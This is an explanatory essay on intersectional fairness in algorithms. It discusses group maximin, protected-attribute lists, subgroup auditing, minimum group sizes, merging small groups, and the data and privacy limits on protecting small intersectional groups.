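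Looking only at individuals can also overlook discrimination. Suppose 10 percent of people get a utility of 0.20 and everyone else gets 0.80. If only individuals' final utilities count, it makes no difference whether the 10 percent are scattered at random or are exactly the Black women in the population. Maximin over combinations of race and gender distinguishes the two cases, since the worst-off group averages about 0.74 in the first and 0.20 in the second.

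*Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) raises a similar objection to giving every individual an equal chance of a good outcome. This standard ignores race and gender, so Kong doubts that it addresses bias against women of colour in particular.

A defender of the individual view can reply that people's prospects matter as well as their outcomes. If bad outcomes are random, everyone has an expected utility of 0.74, whereas in the discriminatory case every Black woman has an expected utility of 0.20. This is a good reply, but a designer usually has to estimate a person's prospects from the outcomes of similar people, so groups are still needed as evidence even if they have no moral importance of their own.

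### Protected attributes and where to stop

Another approach is to take the list of attributes from anti-discrimination law. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, connect their standard to civil rights and feminist scholarship. They start from the American "four-fifths rule", which treats it as evidence of adverse impact if a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. They extend the comparison to all combinations of protected attributes and replace four-fifths with an adjustable limit, ε:

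$$e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{P(\text{outcome}\mid g)}{P(\text{outcome}\mid g')}\le e^{\varepsilon}\qquad\text{for every pair of groups } g,g'$$

Setting ε to 0.22 gives the original four-fifths threshold. This standard limits inequality rather than raising the minimum, but a designer could use the same groups for group maximin. With a legal list, the designer cannot leave out an attribute just because it is inconvenient.

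Kong objects that the law may not yet protect everyone who needs protection. For instance, American and international law began to protect people from discrimination over sexual orientation and gender identity only relatively recently. A designer who had followed an earlier list of legally protected traits would have ignored both.

The number of combinations is also a problem. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, note that a survey might offer 6 options for religion, 7 for race and 20 for country of origin. Those three attributes alone produce 840 combinations. Wu, Blume and Yeung propose allowing small differences in false negative rates between groups instead of requiring exact equality, and defining fairness narrowly for each use. A tolerance makes the requirements easier to satisfy, but it does not determine which combinations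 to include.

Kong illustrates the difficulty with a hiring algorithm that has learned from a company's past employees. Suppose Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities usually succeeded there, while Asian men with American citizenship and West Coast degrees did not. It is unclear whether the second group needs protection or whether its record is a coincidence. Kong argues that a designer must either keep splitting groups until only individuals remain or stop at a point that others can call arbitrary.

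Designers can more easily defend where they stop dividing people into smaller groups if they give reasons that others can examine. A history of discrimination, for example, is a reason to compare Asian women with other applicants even if nobody can list every group with a similar claim.

### Groups found in the data

The auditing and multicalibration methods of Kearns and colleagues and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues can search very large classes of groups. Their main advantage is that nobody has to predict which combinations of attributes a model will treat badly. If Kong's hiring algorithm rejected the second group of Asian men, a search over citizenship and university could find them even though their group has no name. Losing a job harms these applicants as much as it would harm members of a named group.

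But some of these groups may have no social meaning. An algorithm could find that a model works badly for people under 34 whose postcodes end in an even number. Those people may have nothing else in common, and the pattern may not appear in another sample. Giving them priority over a larger group with a history of exclusion would be hard to justify, even if their measured average utility were slightly lower.

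Letting an algorithm create the categories also risks assigning a non-binary person to a gender they do not identify with, as Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) warn in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*. They consider regrouping more acceptable when it draws on knowledge of the people involved. In the 2000 American census, for instance, 97 percent of people who chose "Other" as their race also identified as Hispanic, so the category consisted almost entirely of one ethnic group.

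A search also cannot find groups that the data do not describe. Kong cites the experience of Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is non-binary, with airport scanners that let operators select only "male" or "female". Either choice can trigger an alarm, because the scanner compares Costanza-Chock's body with a standard male or female one. No combination of the recorded attributes would reveal the false alarm rate for non-binary people.

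Gohar and Cheng conclude that methods risk repeating the gerrymandering they are meant to prevent when they consider only groups that an algorithm can identify efficiently. They recommend involving more of the people affected in choosing the groups. That could reveal missing categories, though the participants would still have to decide how finely to divide them.

### Structures of oppression and table cells

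Kong's broader criticism is that intersectionality mainly concerns systems of oppression, such as racism and sexism, and not combinations of attributes. One of Kong's examples is a study of three commercial face recognition systems, which had error rates between 20.8 and 34.7 percent for Black women but no higher than 0.8 percent for white men. Kong attributes the gap to training images that mostly showed white people and men. Kong traces that imbalance to the unconscious assumptions of the workers who collect images, the lack of Black women among developers, and the weak position of poorly paid data workers. Equalising the error rates would leave most of these causes in place.

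Crenshaw makes a similar point about domestic violence. Poverty, childcare responsibilities, discrimination at work and a lack of translated information can combine to keep women of colour in abusive relationships. A shelter cannot work out how to help women just by dividing them into finer categories.

Kong mainly criticises requiring equal rates for all groups, but one of Kong's examples also applies to group maximin. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy department that has 11 places. Equal admission rates would give the white men 10 places and the Black women 1. Kong argues that this preserves the underrepresentation of Black women, and that admitting two or all three of them may be fairer.

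If the designer counts admission as 1 and rejection as 0, group maximin also gives the Black women one place, because both groups then have an average of one third. The result changes if utility includes applicants' wider prospects. If the Black women start at 0.20 and the white men at 0.50, and admission adds 0.30, group maximin admits all three Black women and eight white men. The group averages are then 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 0.30 and 0.60 under the equal-rate policy.

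This part of the criticism is therefore more about what the designer measures than about maximising the worst-off group's utility. A broader measure of utility can account for existing disadvantage, but it is harder to estimate. A better admissions rule would also not change a department that discouraged Black women from applying.

Researchers who count subgroups mostly accept these limits. Wang and colleagues do not treat fairness as a purely algorithmic problem, and warn that patterns in data do not reveal the structure of society. Himmelreich and colleagues agree that intersectional fairness probably requires more than measuring models. But the face recognition study found such a large gap because it compared combinations of gender and skin colour. Kong also wants researchers to keep such categories, but to examine them in relation to power.

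Wang and colleagues advise separating the groups used in training from those used in evaluation. They tested this on Californian census data by treating Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders as one group, two groups or more than ten. They always evaluated the models on the finest division, comparing how often each group's positive cases received a positive prediction. Training on the finest groups did not always produce the smallest gap between groups. For predictions of long journeys to work, the smallest gap from any method was 3 percentage points, which Kearns and colleagues' algorithm achieved with only two groups.

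They therefore recommend using both social knowledge and experiment to choose training groups, but evaluating models on the finest-grained groups available, with error bars. A designer can do this without giving every fine-grained group the power to determine the policy. However, an evaluation protects a group only if someone acts on the result.

### The moral case for and against a minimum size

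There are two main reasons to set a minimum group size. Without a minimum, the group with the lowest estimated utility may just have had an unlucky sample, so the policy may give priority to the wrong people. A minimum also prevents the policy from imposing large losses on everyone else for a small gain to a tiny group.

These justifications support different rules. A designer worried about noise can lower the minimum share as the sample grows. The worry about sacrifice concerns a group's share of the population, so more data does not remove it. But group size is a crude way to limit sacrifice, because it ignores how much the group would gain and others would lose.

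The argument against a minimum size is that it removes separate protection from people who may need it most. Himmelreich and colleagues object to lower standards for small groups on the basis of a principle they call "minimal justice". It requires only that disadvantaged groups count at least as much as others, which makes it weaker than prioritarianism. Kong adds that a group may be missing from the data because of oppression, and that protecting only groups large enough for statistical analysis is arbitrary.

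For example, suppose a group is 1.5 percent of the population, but its members are half as likely as others to appear in the data. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 76 of them instead of 150. If the minimum group size is 100, the group loses its separate protection only because it is underrepresented.

The same minimum size can also protect narrower subgroups of some people than of others. Suppose the minimum is 1 percent of the population and the attributes are independent. If each attribute divides the population in half, a group defined by six of them contains about 1.6 percent of people and therefore counts. But if 2 percent of people have a certain disability, adding one evenly divided attribute, such as sex, leaves 1 percent, and adding a second, such as age, leaves 0.5 percent. The rule would count women with the disability as a group but not young women with the disability, while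 protecting many far more specific groups of non-disabled people.

A minimum group size also does not limit the total number of people who lose separate protection. If the groups are 1,024 equal cells, a 1 percent minimum excludes all of them. Molina and Loiseau's standard instead limits the share of people who face more than a chosen level of discrimination. With a limit of 1 percent, that means fewer than 10,000 people in a population of one million. Gohar and Cheng think such an approach may be preferable when data are sparse, but Himmelreich and colleagues object that it still permits severe discrimination against a few people.

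### Merging groups, setting thresholds and collecting data

Merging small cells keeps everyone in a group that counts, but it can hide the people the designer wants to protect. Wang and colleagues suggest that merging a small group with a similar one during training may help the small group, because the model then has more examples to learn from.

Whether this works depends on the task. Researchers trained models on equal numbers of people from one group at a time, then measured how well each model ranked Black women with positive outcomes above those with negative ones. A score of 50 is no better than chance. The margins of error were 1 or 2 points.

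| Prediction task | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| Public health insurance | 74 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| Long journey to work | 67 | 63 | 64 | 59 |

For income, data from any group worked about equally well. For health insurance, a mixture of data from white women and Black men was nearly as good as data from Black women. For journeys to work, adding data from Black women improved the predictions further. Whether merging groups in training does harm could therefore depend on the task, and the designer needs some data on the small group to find out.

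Under a threshold of sufficiency, like the one in Himmelreich and colleagues' optimist's and pessimist's tests, a tiny group that reaches the threshold can no longer demand sacrifices from others. This protects small groups without giving them unlimited priority, but someone must choose the threshold and decide what to do if no policy meets it. Suppose the threshold is 0.50, and a designer can raise either one group from 0.30 to 0.45 or another from 0.48 to 0.50. A designer who minimises the number of groups below the threshold would help the second group and leave the worst-off group at 0.30.

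Collecting more data avoids some of these compromises. If a group is 0.1 percent of the population, a random sample needs 100,000 people to include about 100 of its members. Recruiting members directly takes far fewer people, but the researcher has to know who belongs to the group. Wang and colleagues recommend considering more detailed demographic data when experts think important differences are missing, while taking privacy into account. Himmelreich and colleagues consider the wish to keep a good fairness score a bad reason not to collect more data, though they do not argue that organisations should always collect it.

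Privacy is a particular concern for intersectional groups because a combination of attributes can identify someone. Publishing the average for a group of one reveals that person's result, and in a group of two, each person can work out the other's result from the average and their own. An organisation can avoid publishing such averages, but it still has to store sensitive information, such as people's disabilities or sexual orientation, which someone could steal or misuse.

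Some researchers and companies now use language models to simulate survey respondents, but this cannot replace collecting data from real members of small groups. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should specify subgroups before testing such simulations and report the results for each one, because good overall accuracy can hide errors about small groups. It also calls for tests of whether a group's simulated members vary as much as its real ones, since language models tend to make their answers too similar. Checking either accuracy or variation requires data from real members of the group.
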